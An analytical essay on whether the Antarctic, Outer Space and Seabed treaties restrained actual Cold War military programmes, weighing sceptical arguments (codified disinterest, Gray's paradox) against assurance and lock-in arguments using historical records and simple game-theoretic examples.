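# Did the Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties restrain real military programmes or ban what no one wanted?

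## What the three treaties prohibit, and how to tell whether they restrained anyone

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 are Cold War agreements that each bar some or all weapons from a whole place: a continent, outer space and the ocean floor. The United States and the Soviet Union joined all three, which remain in force. *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, the U.S. State Department's history of the space treaty, uses the label "nonarmament" for such treaties, which keep weapons out of a place rather than reduce existing stocks. A more descriptive name is domain-closing treaty.

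Scholars disagree about whether these treaties restrained anyone. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, records verdicts on the space treaty that range from a prescient step towards demilitarisation to an easy agreement. Sceptics think the parties banned something they had already decided not to do. Defenders share the view of President Nixon. In 1969, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, he asked for a seabed agreement that would, like the earlier two, "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start". Under either view, we would expect no bombs in orbit and no missiles on the seabed, so the absence of these weapons cannot settle the argument.

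### The texts

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959, and it entered into force on 23 June 1961. Its prohibition is the widest of the three. Article I of the United Nations text, *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and bans "any measures of a military nature", such as bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and the testing of any type of weapon, conventional or nuclear. States may still send military personnel and equipment there for research or other peaceful purposes. Article V also bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose, and the disposal of radioactive waste. The treaty applies south of 60 degrees south, including the ice shelves, but does not affect any state's rights on the high seas in that area.

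Article IV deals with territory. Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and their claims often overlapped, as Time's *Disarming the Penguins* reported just after the signing. The United States and the Soviet Union claimed no part and recognised nobody else's claim. Under the treaty, no party gives up an existing claim or accepts a rival's, and none may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken any claim. So even if the treaty did not ban garrisons, sending one would not strengthen a government's legal claim.

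The treaty also provides unusually strong inspection rights. States with decision-making status at its regular meetings may send observers to any station, at any time, with complete freedom of access, and may fly over any area. Governments must announce their expeditions, stations and military personnel in advance. The meetings continue. The *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that 29 parties with decision-making status and 15 without it sent representatives to Hiroshima in May 2026.

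Two agreements of 1963 came before the space treaty. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The text in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* allows underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris reaches places outside the testing state's territory. On 17 October, the UN General Assembly adopted *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), known as Resolution 1884, without a vote, after the Soviet Union had stopped linking the subject to American missile bases abroad. The resolution welcomed statements by the two superpowers that they did not intend to station weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological weapons) in space, and called on all states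 to refrain from doing so. It was a declaratory ban, a public statement of intent without binding force or inspection. Until 1967, therefore, a superpower could have kept a nuclear weapon in orbit without breaking a treaty, as long as it did not explode it there, but it would have gone back on its public statement.

The Outer Space Treaty turned that promise into law. It opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October. In Article IV, the parties undertake not to place or station nuclear weapons or any other weapons of mass destruction anywhere in space, including Earth orbit. The article goes much further on the Moon and other celestial bodies, where it follows the Antarctic model by allowing only peaceful uses and banning military bases, installations and fortifications, tests of any type of weapon, and military manoeuvres. It does not ban conventional weapons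 in orbit. Nor does the treaty prohibit launching ballistic missiles through space, as the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* points out. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the main nuclear delivery system of the period, remained legal because they travel through space without entering orbit. The treaty had 115 parties in June 2024.

Verification is much weaker in space than in Antarctica. The Outer Space Treaty lets parties visit one another's stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable advance notice, but it gives no one the right to inspect a satellite. When the United States supported Resolution 1884, it considered its tracking systems good enough to detect launches and objects in orbit, according to the U.S. Department of State, but detecting an object does not show what it carries.

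The Seabed Treaty opened for signature on 11 February 1971 and entered into force on 18 May 1972. The text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, as *Seabed Treaty* (1971) bans parties from placing weapons of mass destruction on or under the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone twelve miles wide. It also bans structures and launching installations there that are specifically designed to store, test or use such weapons. Inside the zone, the ban does not bind the coastal state. A submarine carrying nuclear missiles does not breach the treaty, because it is not fixed to the bottom. The treaty also allows conventional weapons and listening devices on the ocean floor. A party may observe others' activities beyond the zone if it does not interfere with them. If its doubts persist, it can ask for consultations, then for further procedures that the parties agree on, which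 may include inspection, and finally go to the Security Council.

The treaties also differ in how easily a party can withdraw. A party to the Seabed Treaty can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice but no reason. The Antarctic Treaty was much harder to leave. For the first thirty years, no party could call the review conference that opens the way to withdrawal. After that, a party could give notice only if an amendment adopted at the conference had not entered into force within two years, and the notice took another two years to run. Time therefore described the continent as guaranteed for 34 years.

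### Why the question is counterfactual

A treaty restrained a government if the government would have behaved differently without it. No archive directly records what would have happened without the treaty, and compliance is a poor substitute for that evidence. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) describe a school board member who counts mistakes at orchestra concerts. She finds as few in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, as in a rival district that has not, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier music. Governments also choose which treaties to join, so a record of compliance may only mean that they promised nothing difficult.

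To tell whether a treaty restrained a state, we need to measure the treaty's depth, which is the gap between what the state does under it and what it would have done without it. Downs and colleagues instead work from what a treaty requires, and accept that what it achieves can be quite different. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, the SALT interim agreement of 1972, was shallow when measured by this gap. It froze the number of ICBM launchers when the United States was building none, let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun, and allowed both sides more missiles on submarines. The later treaty on intermediate-range missiles looks deeper, since it required the destruction of a whole class of weapons.

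Measuring a treaty's depth requires an estimate of what states would have done without it. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough estimates, the situation on the day of signing or a projection of the trend up to that day. Both work for tariffs or pollution, where there is already a quantity to cut, but they fail for a ban on something that does not exist yet. With no bombs in orbit and no missiles on the seabed, the starting level and the trend are both zero, so either method will give a preventive treaty a depth of zero, even if an air force had already scheduled the first launch. Judging these treaties therefore requires other evidence of what states were going to do, and the best available is the record of their plans.

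Research on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has faced a similar difficulty despite having far more data. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three kinds of member. Some countries never wanted nuclear weapons and joined gladly. Some wanted them, joined under pressure and then found the way blocked. Others joined under one government and regretted it under a later one. All three look alike from outside, because a country that wants nuclear weapons has every reason to hide it. One study the essay discusses, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, compared members with otherwise similar non-members and put the yearly chance of pursuing a bomb at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members. Even that result depends on having measured everything that made some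 countries keener than others to get the bomb. With only three places and two leading military powers to study, the Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties offer too few cases for such a comparison, which leaves close study of individual cases. The essay recommends that method as a fallback but warns that secrecy often hides when a programme began and ended.

Political scientists say that a treaty screens if it merely sorts willing states from unwilling ones, and constrains if it changes what its members do. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether states comply because they are bound or because of the conditions that led them to sign. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The constraining power of international treaties*, replied that a treaty can do both, so evidence of screening does not rule out constraint. Their reply is especially strong for treaties of unlimited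 duration. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, argues that every state gives something up when it legally forswears nuclear weapons, because nobody can predict the security environment far ahead. A government with no use for orbital bombs in 1967 still gave up the freedom to deploy them if it wanted them in 1987.

### A ladder for military plans

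Plans differ enormously in how much they reveal about intentions. A general's speech about bases on the Moon and a missile on a test stand are both evidence of interest, but only the missile has cost anyone real money. Sorting plans by how far they got makes them comparable across the three places:

1. Idea: an officer, scientist or official proposes a weapon or a base, with no organised work behind the proposal.
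2. Concept study: a paper design or feasibility report, with no approved budget to build anything.
3. Funded development: a government has approved money to design and build hardware.
4. Test: somebody has fired, flown or otherwise tried out the hardware.
5. Deployment: armed forces have the system in place and ready for use.

Proliferation researchers use a similar scale; Philipp Bleek's work, which CSIS cites, distinguishes between exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons. The wide gap on this ladder is between the second rung and the third. Armed forces study many things they will never buy, partly to find out whether an opponent might buy them, and a study doesn't commit them to going further. Approved development money means that a plan was chosen over other uses of the budget. Because secret programmes leave incomplete records, a plan reached at least the rung the records show,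 and later disclosures can only move it up.

### Five tests

One test of whether a treaty restrained a military programme is how far the plan had advanced when governments negotiated the ban. The treaty had something to stop if the system was in funded development or beyond, but very little if it was only an idea or a concept study. An early ban may still have had an effect, because such bans are meant to take hold before a programme is funded.

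The next test is the date of cancellation. If a government dropped a system before the treaty because of cost, accuracy or vulnerability, the treaty did not cause the cancellation. Downs and colleagues apply this reasoning to the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, where most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification. The test can mislead when negotiations are long, since a ministry that expects a ban may stop funding a system in advance. The reasons officials gave at the time are therefore better evidence than the dates alone.

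A ban on something useful also provokes opposition, so another test is whether anyone with power fought it, and why. In the seabed talks, the Soviet draft would have outlawed every military use of the ocean floor, including the fixed systems the United States used to track submarines. According to FAS, Washington regarded those systems as essential to its defence and also held that so broad a ban would be impossible to verify. The final treaty covers only weapons of mass destruction. An objection made to protect an existing system is good evidence that a ban would take away something useful, and much better evidence than an objection on principle to closing off any option. Formal votes are weaker evidence still. The US Senate approved the Outer Space Treaty by 88 to 0, which is equally consistent with the treaty being worthless and with its being widely admired.

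What states did after signing is the most direct evidence, provided one looks at their budgets and hardware as well as their activity in the prohibited area. A cancelled programme is evidence of restraint, and a redesign that stays just within the treaty's wording is weaker evidence. If spending shifts to a permitted substitute, the treaty has changed the form of the competition but perhaps not its size. Continued research does not by itself show bad faith, because states often keep a line of work going in case the other side breaks or leaves an agreement.

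A ban is tested hardest when a new technology makes the weapon attractive again or a new government wants it, as when later leaders of an NPT member regret having joined. If the ban only ever reflected a lack of interest, governments should then withdraw openly, violate it secretly or reinterpret the text to suit themselves. If they want the weapon but still hold back, and their own papers show that the treaty was a reason, the ban has restrained them somewhat, even if they gave up nothing they wanted when they signed. This test needs evidence that somebody did want the weapon again. Without it, fifty years of compliance is consistent with both sides of the argument.

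## The case that the treaties banned only what no one wanted

Sceptics argue that there are no bombs in orbit or missiles on the ocean floor because governments found, before they signed the treaties, that they could threaten each other more cheaply from the ground or from submarines. On this view, the treaties banned weapons that governments were never going to buy, which can be called codified disinterest. Sceptics have developed this case most fully for the Outer Space Treaty.

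### An easy agreement about space

Stephen Buono, the historian who wrote *The Province of All Mankind*, describes a popular view of the Outer Space Treaty as "low-hanging fruit". On this view, weapons in space were technically difficult, and the ground was still the cheapest and most efficient place to launch nuclear warheads from. The United States therefore lost little by giving up the option, and could show that the superpowers were still able to cooperate during the Vietnam War. Many scholars add that nobody would have signed if the technology had been ready.

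The 1966 negotiations over the Outer Space Treaty fit this view well. President Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May, and both sides submitted drafts on 16 June. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, later recalled that the two sides already agreed on about 80 per cent when talks opened in Geneva on 12 July. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet one covered all of space. The American delegates quickly accepted the wider version because, in Buono's account, it did not interfere with anything the United States planned to do there. The two sides argued hardest over whether inspectors could enter a lunar base at any time, and whether a country that let one power build a satellite-tracking station had to offer the same to the other. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, pressed Goldberg to finish quickly, since an early treaty would show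 that cooperation had survived Vietnam. In the seabed talks, by contrast, the United States fought to protect its submarine-tracking systems.

However, the easy talks of 1966 are weaker evidence than they look, because both governments had already announced in 1963 that they did not intend to station weapons of mass destruction in space. The wider treaty left American plans undisturbed, but by then the United States had already given its word. To find out whether the ban displaced any plans, we need to know what each side was planning before October 1963. If nobody would have signed once the technology was ready, that is an argument for signing early, but it does not show whether signing early achieved anything.

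During the debate over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's programme for missile defences, some of them in space, the American historian Walter McDougall called the Outer Space Treaty "all show and no substance" as a means of keeping space free of weapons. He did credit it with opening space to developing countries and helping space technology develop in an orderly way. But he mocked diplomats for celebrating as though, without a treaty, squads of astronauts and cosmonauts would have fought a colonial war on the Moon with ray guns.

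The joke is a fair criticism of the treaty's Moon clauses if nobody was going to send soldiers there. It is a weaker criticism of the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, because military planners took those weapons more seriously. McDougall also judged the treaty by a standard its text does not set, since Article IV leaves conventional weapons in orbit legal. Buono agrees that the treaty did little to slow work on anti-satellite weapons and other conventional space weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. That work is evidence that the ban was narrow, but a narrow ban can still restrain military programmes.

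The political scientist Everett Dolman, a realist who explains what states do by their pursuit of power and security, is more sceptical still. In his reading, which Buono also reports, the treaty was a "slick diplomatic maneuver" that bought time for the United States and checked Soviet expansion, and the talks were a contest over who could look more cooperative. *Why the vagueness of the Outer Space Treaty*, an opinion piece in The Space Review, applies similar reasoning to the drafting, arguing that the major powers left terms vague on purpose so that they could interpret them to suit their later interests, and that they have had little reason to tighten them since. That may be right about mining the Moon or about technology with both civilian and military uses. It is much less convincing about the ban on stationing nuclear weapons in orbit, which is one of the treaty's clearest terms.

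Dolman's reading is also hard to reconcile with the claim that no one wanted what the treaty banned, because a manoeuvre can check Soviet expansion only if the Soviet Union would otherwise have expanded. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival as three aims that governments pursue through such agreements. A treaty that one side wants for advantage may restrain the other considerably, so cynical motives don't show that a treaty is empty. Buono objects to Dolman that the space treaty was more than a superpower bargain, because lawyers had been working on its principles since Sputnik and developing countries helped to shape the final text. I think he is right about its origins, but sincere motives don't show that a treaty restrains anyone, since idealistic lawyers can easily ban something that no military wants.

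The drafts that failed are better evidence for the sceptics. In 1961 the Inter-American Bar Association issued a "Magna Carta of Space", written mainly by the New York lawyer William Hyman, which would have permanently banned war in, by or through space. Its terms were so absolute that specialists in space law never seriously considered it. The Outer Space Treaty, signed six years later, did not ban ballistic missiles or military satellites. The Soviet proposal to ban all military use of the ocean floor also failed. In both cases a stricter ban had been proposed, and governments chose one that allowed what their armed forces were already using. The Antarctic Treaty fits this pattern less well because it bans all military measures.

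### Schelling's warning about symbols

In the early 1960s Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped to found the modern theory of arms control, blamed the public outcry against orbital bombs on "intellectual laziness", according to *The Province of All Mankind*. He thought people were not judging the weapons on their merits. Campaigners treated a ban as a test of whether governments were serious about disarmament. They thought that if the superpowers could not agree to keep weapons out of a place that was difficult and expensive to arm, there was little hope of cutting missiles or bombers.

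Schelling did not expect orbital bombs to replace bombers, land-based missiles or submarines, but he thought that adding them might make the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, less confident of getting away with a surprise attack. If so, a ban would weaken deterrence. He compared the campaigners to someone who gives up smoking for his health and makes it a test of willpower, and who may then stick to his resolution even if he later learns that smoking is good for him.

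Half of this supports the sceptics' suspicion that the ban appealed to people as a symbol, and a convenient one because space was hard to arm anyway. But Schelling worried that the ban might give up something useful, which it could not do if orbital bombs were worthless. His smoker also keeps his promise after his reason for making it has gone. A government that did the same would be restrained by its promise, even if the restraint was foolish.

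### How a state can comply perfectly and give up nothing

Downs and colleagues make the sceptical case about treaties in general. Other scholars had found that states usually comply with international agreements even where there is little enforcement. They concluded that enforcement matters less than people think and that the remaining lapses are mostly management problems. Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance is high but rejected the conclusion, because governments write their own treaties and can choose terms that are easy to keep.

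Suppose a treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Let *w* be the number of weapons a state would deploy there without the treaty, and *t* the number it deploys under it. The state complies if *t* is zero, and the depth of the agreement for that state is *w* − *t*.

| State | Weapons without the treaty (*w*) | Weapons under the treaty (*t*) | Complies? | Depth (*w* − *t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
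| B | 20 | 0 | Yes | 20 |
| C | 20 | 5 | No | 15 |

State A deploys no weapons and would have deployed none without the treaty, so it complies fully but the treaty has not restrained it. State B also deploys none, but without the treaty it would have put twenty weapons in orbit. State C is cheating, yet the treaty has changed its behaviour far more than A's. An inspector who counts weapons sees only *t*, the number deployed under the treaty, so he can catch C but cannot tell A from B. Sceptics believe that both superpowers were like State A.

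The case has to hold for each superpower separately, because a clause can restrict one party's plans without affecting the other's. Morton Halperin, who worked at the Pentagon, gives an example. In 1968, as American officials prepared for the first talks on strategic weapons, the military did not want to include missile submarines in a proposed freeze. Halperin (1983), in *Arms Control*, recalls asking an officer for the numbers, which he gives only as rough approximations. The United States had 41 such submarines and planned to have 41 in ten years' time, while the Soviet Union had nine and would have about fifty. If both sides had kept to a freeze, it would have left American plans unchanged and stopped the Soviet Union from adding about 41 submarines. Likewise, even if the Pentagon had no use for orbital bombs, we could infer very little from that about Soviet plans.

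The selection argument is sound, but limited. It explains how states could comply perfectly with a treaty that required no change in their behaviour, so compliance alone is not evidence that a treaty restrained anyone. Sceptics still need separate evidence to show that any particular treaty required no change.

Depth can also change over time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that State A has no use for orbital weapons in 1967, but that there is a one in ten chance it will want fifty of them in 1987 because of a new technology or a more frightening rival. If the treaty would certainly hold, its expected depth in 1987 is 0.1 × 50, or five weapons. If there is only an even chance that the state would keep its promise once it wanted the weapons, the expected depth falls to 2.5. A sceptic who accepts that the future is uncertain has to believe either that nobody was ever likely to want these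 weapons, or that a government that did want them would have left the treaty. The second belief is reasonable on its face, since the Outer Space and Seabed treaties are both easy to leave.

### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray thought that arms control as a whole was bound to fail. In *House of Cards* (1992), he argued that the more strongly states are motivated to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. He called this the Arms Control Paradox. Sibylle Bauer summarises the position as the claim that arms control is "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible", though she thinks it arguably remains useful.

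The argument starts from the idea that weapons are a symptom of political conflict. Friendly states don't need arms control treaties with each other. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, points out that the United States neither wants nor needs such a treaty with Britain or France. Hostile states do need them, but they will not give up weapons that serve the aims that divide them. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director, held a similar view a decade before Gray's book. According to Halperin, Rostow's idea of a sensible agreement was Rush–Bagot, between the United States and Canada.

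Gray's followers can argue that bitter rivals were able to sign the three treaties because the treaties covered things that didn't matter to their rivalry. Wirtz, Gallagher and colleagues (2022), in *Roundtable 13-9*, a discussion of a book on arms control, quote Gray's aphorism that "arms control works best when least needed" and call the Antarctic Treaty "strategically unimportant". Halperin's history also helps the sceptics, though he was a committed supporter of arms control. He writes that, as late as 1968, the implications for arms control had no effect on American decisions about weapons. He counts only one agreement from before the 1970s, the 1963 test ban, as a major one affecting nuclear forces.

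Halperin answers the paradox by arguing that conflict makes arms control worth having. Two enemies can both want to avoid a war that neither would choose, and to spend less on preparing for it. His main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which stopped both superpowers from building nationwide defences against missiles. The Soviet Union had begun to deploy such a system. President Johnson had agreed to start an American one, on condition that his government also made a serious attempt to negotiate a ban, and the Senate later preserved the programme by a single vote. Both rivals therefore gave up something that one was already building and the other had decided to build, which seems to me enough to refute the paradox as a general law, although the paradox may still fit Antarctica, space and the ocean floor.

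Today's sceptics do not consider the ABM Treaty a success. Trachtenberg argues that it left Americans undefended while the Soviet Union carried out its greatest build-up of missiles capable of destroying American forces. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) argues more broadly that the United States keeps its agreements to the letter, and even holds back programmes that might violate their spirit, while its adversaries ignore terms that become inconvenient. She complains that Washington still observes the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear tests, even though the Senate rejected it.

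These complaints are about treaties that bind one side too tightly, so they don't support the view that treaties bind nobody. If Dodge is right about American habits, we should expect the three earlier treaties to have restrained at least the United States whenever it had something to restrain.

Gray had made a similar point in "Space Arms Control: A Skeptical View" (Air University Review, 1985). He opposed a proposed five-year ban on space weapons, which its supporters argued was too short to affect SDI. He wrote that both superpowers tended to become "near-permanently bound" by what they had signed, and that even a temporary ban would affect SDI's budget, create a lobby for preserving the ban, and be extremely difficult to end after five years. By his reasoning, an agreement that requires neither side to give anything up when it is signed could later prevent a weapon that somebody wants.

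The same article contains an argument for the other side. Gray thought that treaties depend on a friendly political climate and on the technology of their time, and that the climate had already turned against the ABM Treaty and the technology was starting to outgrow it. The United States did leave the treaty, as he wanted, but not until 2002. By then it had kept the treaty for thirty years, even though influential people inside and outside the government regarded it as a mistake.

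### What would count against the sceptics

Gray's paradox can easily become circular. If we treat the signing of an agreement as proof that its subject was unimportant, no archival evidence could show that an agreement mattered. Sceptics therefore need evidence of a lack of interest that is independent of the treaty, such as a budget request that a minister rejected as too expensive before anyone proposed a ban.

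The sceptics also need to say who "no one" is. Some American generals did want weapons in orbit, so the claim can only mean that nobody with the authority to fund the banned weapons wanted them. That version is reasonable but easy to undermine, because the people with that authority change. A single memorandum from a later defence minister who wanted a banned weapon but held back because of the treaty would seriously weaken the sceptics' case. So would an order that stopped a funded programme because a ban was coming. A violation would be harder to interpret, because it would prove that somebody wanted the weapon, contradicting the claim that the treaties codified disinterest, but would also support Dodge's belief that adversaries ignore what they sign.

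Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the sceptical case. Buono reports that certain American officials in the early 1960s thought nuclear warheads in orbit would be feasible in the near term but still argued for holding back, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would do the same. Such reluctance is conditional, since an official who doesn't want a weapon while the other side lacks it may want it once the other side has it. Defenders of the treaties argue that a ban can prevent this by reassuring both sides.

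## The case that the treaties stopped a competition before it started

Defenders of the treaties can accept much of what the sceptics say about motives. Perhaps neither superpower wanted bombs in orbit for their own sake, but governments also build weapons because they fear that a rival will. The defenders' assurance argument is that a treaty can reduce this fear and so prevent a competition that neither side wanted. Their lock-in argument is that a promise becomes hard to break even if a government gives up little by making it, so it may hold after somebody does want the weapon.

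### Fear of the other side's bombs

Buono's chapter *The Cosmic Bomb* describes a September 1962 speech by Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defense. Gilpatric said that stationing nuclear weapons in orbit was not a rational strategy for the foreseeable future, and that the United States had no programme to do it. He thought nothing would encourage a Soviet programme more than an American one. But he warned that if the Soviet Union armed space, the United States would follow. If two rivals both take this position, a false alarm may be enough to start an arms race in orbit.

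A false alarm was quite possible. In a 1962 estimate, the CIA thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to pursue orbital weapons with its existing technology, but admitted that its own ability to identify Soviet military space programmes was "poor". Khrushchev boasted that the Soviet Union could replace its cosmonauts with other loads and direct those loads anywhere on Earth. Buono thinks the possibility of a Soviet programme gave Americans a stronger reason to pursue orbital bombs than any benefit from having them.

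In a paper of 1 October 1963, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) described how an arms race in space might develop. When one country develops a weapon, its rival develops a counter, the first country modifies the weapon to evade it, and the rival updates the counter. ACDA called this a "multiplier effect", a term borrowed from economics. In space, bomb-carrying satellites would lead to platforms for controlling them, then to weapons on the ground and in orbit for destroying the platforms, then to defences against those weapons.

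ACDA did not want either side to begin this "grim game" and thought a mutual declaration against orbital bombs might help prevent it, although the United States would still have to take defensive precautions. Kennedy's senior officials on arms control discussed the arrangement on 8 October, according to the list of documents in the U.S. State Department's *October 1963*. The UN adopted Resolution 1884 nine days later.

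ACDA's paper was a forecast by an agency that existed to promote arms control, so it does not prove that such a race was coming. But soldiers made similar forecasts. Shortly after Sputnik, Omar Bradley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that missiles would lead to anti-missiles, which would lead to weapons against the anti-missiles.

### When reassurance changes the outcome

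A treaty could prevent weapons that nobody wanted. Suppose, for example, that two rival states must each decide whether to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The table uses invented numbers to show the value of each outcome to one state, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State deploys | 2 | 1 |

Both states would most like a world without orbital weapons. Each would hold back if it were certain that its rival would too (a payoff of 3 rather than 2), and would deploy if it were certain that its rival would deploy (1 rather than 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game.

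In practice a state has to guess whether its rival will deploy. Let *p* be its estimate of that probability. Holding back is then worth 3(1 − *p*) on average, and deploying is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. Deploying is better when 2 − *p* is greater than 3 − 3*p*, that is, when *p* is above one half.

Suppose each state puts the chance that the other will deploy at 0.6. Deploying is then worth 1.4 and holding back 1.2, so both deploy and each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. If a treaty lowers the estimate to 0.4, holding back is worth 1.8 and deploying 1.6, so neither deploys. The treaty has depth even though the states value the weapons as they did before, because without it both would have deployed them. Evidence that neither government wanted orbital bombs for itself therefore doesn't show that the ban was empty.

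The result depends heavily on the 0 in the table, which is the value of holding back when the rival deploys. If we change it to 2, holding back is worth 3 − *p*, which is always one more than deploying. The state then holds back however frightened it is, and the treaty changes nothing. The same happens with any value above 1, the value of matching the rival. Reassurance therefore matters only if a state would rather match its rival's orbital weapons than leave them unmatched.

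Sceptics' best reply is that some American officials thought Soviet bombs in orbit would matter little. In *A Celestial Magna Carta*, another chapter of his history, Buono reports that Cyrus Vance, a senior Pentagon official, conceded to senators worried about cheating that the Soviet Union could orbit a few nuclear weapons without American knowledge, but said that so few would not be a significant threat. Vance was defending a treaty without satellite inspections, so he had a reason to play down the danger, and he was talking only about a few weapons. Still, if he was right, the United States had no need to match them. It could also answer them with an Air Force missile for destroying satellites, to which Kennedy gave top priority in August 1963.

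Defenders can reply that the table should include political as well as military effects. Gallagher and Steinbruner, in *Origins of the Rules for Space*, argue that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid the political problems of having Soviet nuclear weapons constantly overhead. A president might come under intense pressure to match such weapons even if his advisers considered them inferior to ground-based missiles. That makes the 0 more plausible, but the argument depends on what voters and Congress would have demanded, which is hard to test.

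### Why anyone would believe the promise

Even if the 0 is right, a treaty works by reassurance only if it makes each state less afraid of the other, and a signature may not do this. In the example, a state that secretly plans to deploy gets 2 if its rival holds back and only 1 if its rival deploys too, so it wants its rival to trust the treaty and is willing to sign. The Joint Chiefs similarly feared that a ban would give the Soviet Union time to develop an orbital weapon in secret.

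Inspection may be what made the promise believable, at least in Antarctica. The historian Peter Beck writes that the leading powers of the 1950s feared the continent was gradually being drawn into the Cold War. The Antarctic Treaty's inspection rights answered that fear because a government did not have to take its rival's word. *Pax Antarctica*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, credits the treaty with letting its parties cut their costs and avoid conflict. It also notes that military interest in the continent has diminished, but sceptics would expect this whether or not the treaty reassured anyone.

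A promise is also more believable if breaking it carries a penalty. Suppose that a state which deploys in breach of the treaty loses 0.5 through protests abroad and opposition at home. It will now deploy only if it thinks the chance of its rival deploying is above three quarters, rather than one half. A state that still thought the chance was 0.6 would hold back. Its rival would suffer the same loss for deploying, which gives the state a further reason to be less afraid.

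Governments can also reassure each other without a treaty. Gallagher and Steinbruner describe American policy on anti-satellite weapons (ASATs) as "contingent restraint". The United States kept its work at a low level as long as the Soviet Union did the same, and signalled that it could speed up. When the Soviet Union began testing a non-nuclear satellite interceptor in 1968, the Nixon administration judged it too primitive to be an immediate threat. The administration improved the protection of American satellites but cut research on non-nuclear ASATs, partly because a larger effort might have provoked the Soviet Union into building a better interceptor. The Soviet tests stopped in 1971, and American officials took this as a sign that the restraint was mutual.

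Nixon's decision is good evidence that governments reasoned as the assurance argument supposes, but it is less helpful for showing that treaties were necessary, since no treaty banned these weapons. The restraint did not last, however. The Soviet Union resumed its tests in the mid-1970s, and the United States began developing a more advanced weapon of its own.

### Banning a weapon before it has supporters

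The lock-in argument is that a ban is easier to secure early, when no company has a contract to lose and no officer commands a force that the ban would abolish. George Bunn, ACDA's general counsel during the space treaty negotiations, and John Rhinelander, a legal adviser on the ABM Treaty, wrote in a letter to Arms Control Today, *Outer Space Treaty May Ban Strike Weapons*, that the Eisenhower administration wanted to prohibit military competition in Antarctica and outer space before it occurred. They too use the label "nonarmament" for the two treaties.

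Governments had failed to put the atomic bomb under international control in the mid-1940s, and many space lawyers of the late 1950s thought they would fail in space too if the law again fell behind the technology. Other lawyers thought it was too soon to write space law. Chester Ward, the Navy's judge advocate general, wrote seven months before Sputnik that legislators could not draw up a highway code without knowing how modern cars and trucks performed. His objection has some force, since the drafters of the space treaty dealt with the nuclear weapons that worried them in the 1960s and left a gap for conventional ones.

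Bunn and Rhinelander argued that the parties could still fill this gap if a large majority interpreted the treaty's general commitment to peaceful purposes as a ban on orbiting weapons that strike satellites or missiles. If they were right, an early treaty could become stricter as technology developed. But a government that wanted such weapons would have good reason to reject the interpretation.

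Talks on anti-satellite weapons show what can happen when negotiators start late. President Carter opened them in June 1978, after years of Soviet tests. American officials were reluctant to negotiate about a technology in which they were behind. Many missiles built for other purposes could also destroy satellites, so a ban would have required oversight of dozens of military systems. Three rounds of talks produced no agreement. In 1963, by contrast, the superpowers had agreed in about a month on a resolution against orbital bombs, which neither had yet deployed.

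Sceptics can say that the 1963 agreement was easy to reach because orbital bombs were useless, and that the 1978 talks were hard because satellites had become worth attacking. Relations between the superpowers were also deteriorating by 1978, and Buono thinks this may have mattered more than any particular dispute. The comparison therefore suggests that early bans are easier to get, but it doesn't show whether the easy ones are worth having.

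### What might make a ban hard to abandon

According to Buono's *A Celestial Magna Carta*, the historian Hal Brands sees the Outer Space Treaty as part of a successful campaign by the Johnson administration against the arms race. In his view, it helped create an atmosphere in which the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the strategic weapons agreements became possible. ACDA's own history also credits the measures of 1963, including the resolution on space, with setting the stage for a long process of negotiation. The Antarctic Treaty seems to have had this kind of influence too. According to *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (2019), American officials at first justified it as an isolated case, but some of its negotiators soon wanted to use the idea elsewhere.

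If Brands is right, the space treaty could have been valuable for its contribution to later agreements, even if nobody ever wanted bombs in orbit. The sceptics could therefore still be right about space. The treaty's influence is also hard to separate from that of the Cuban missile crisis, which had already made both governments more willing to negotiate.

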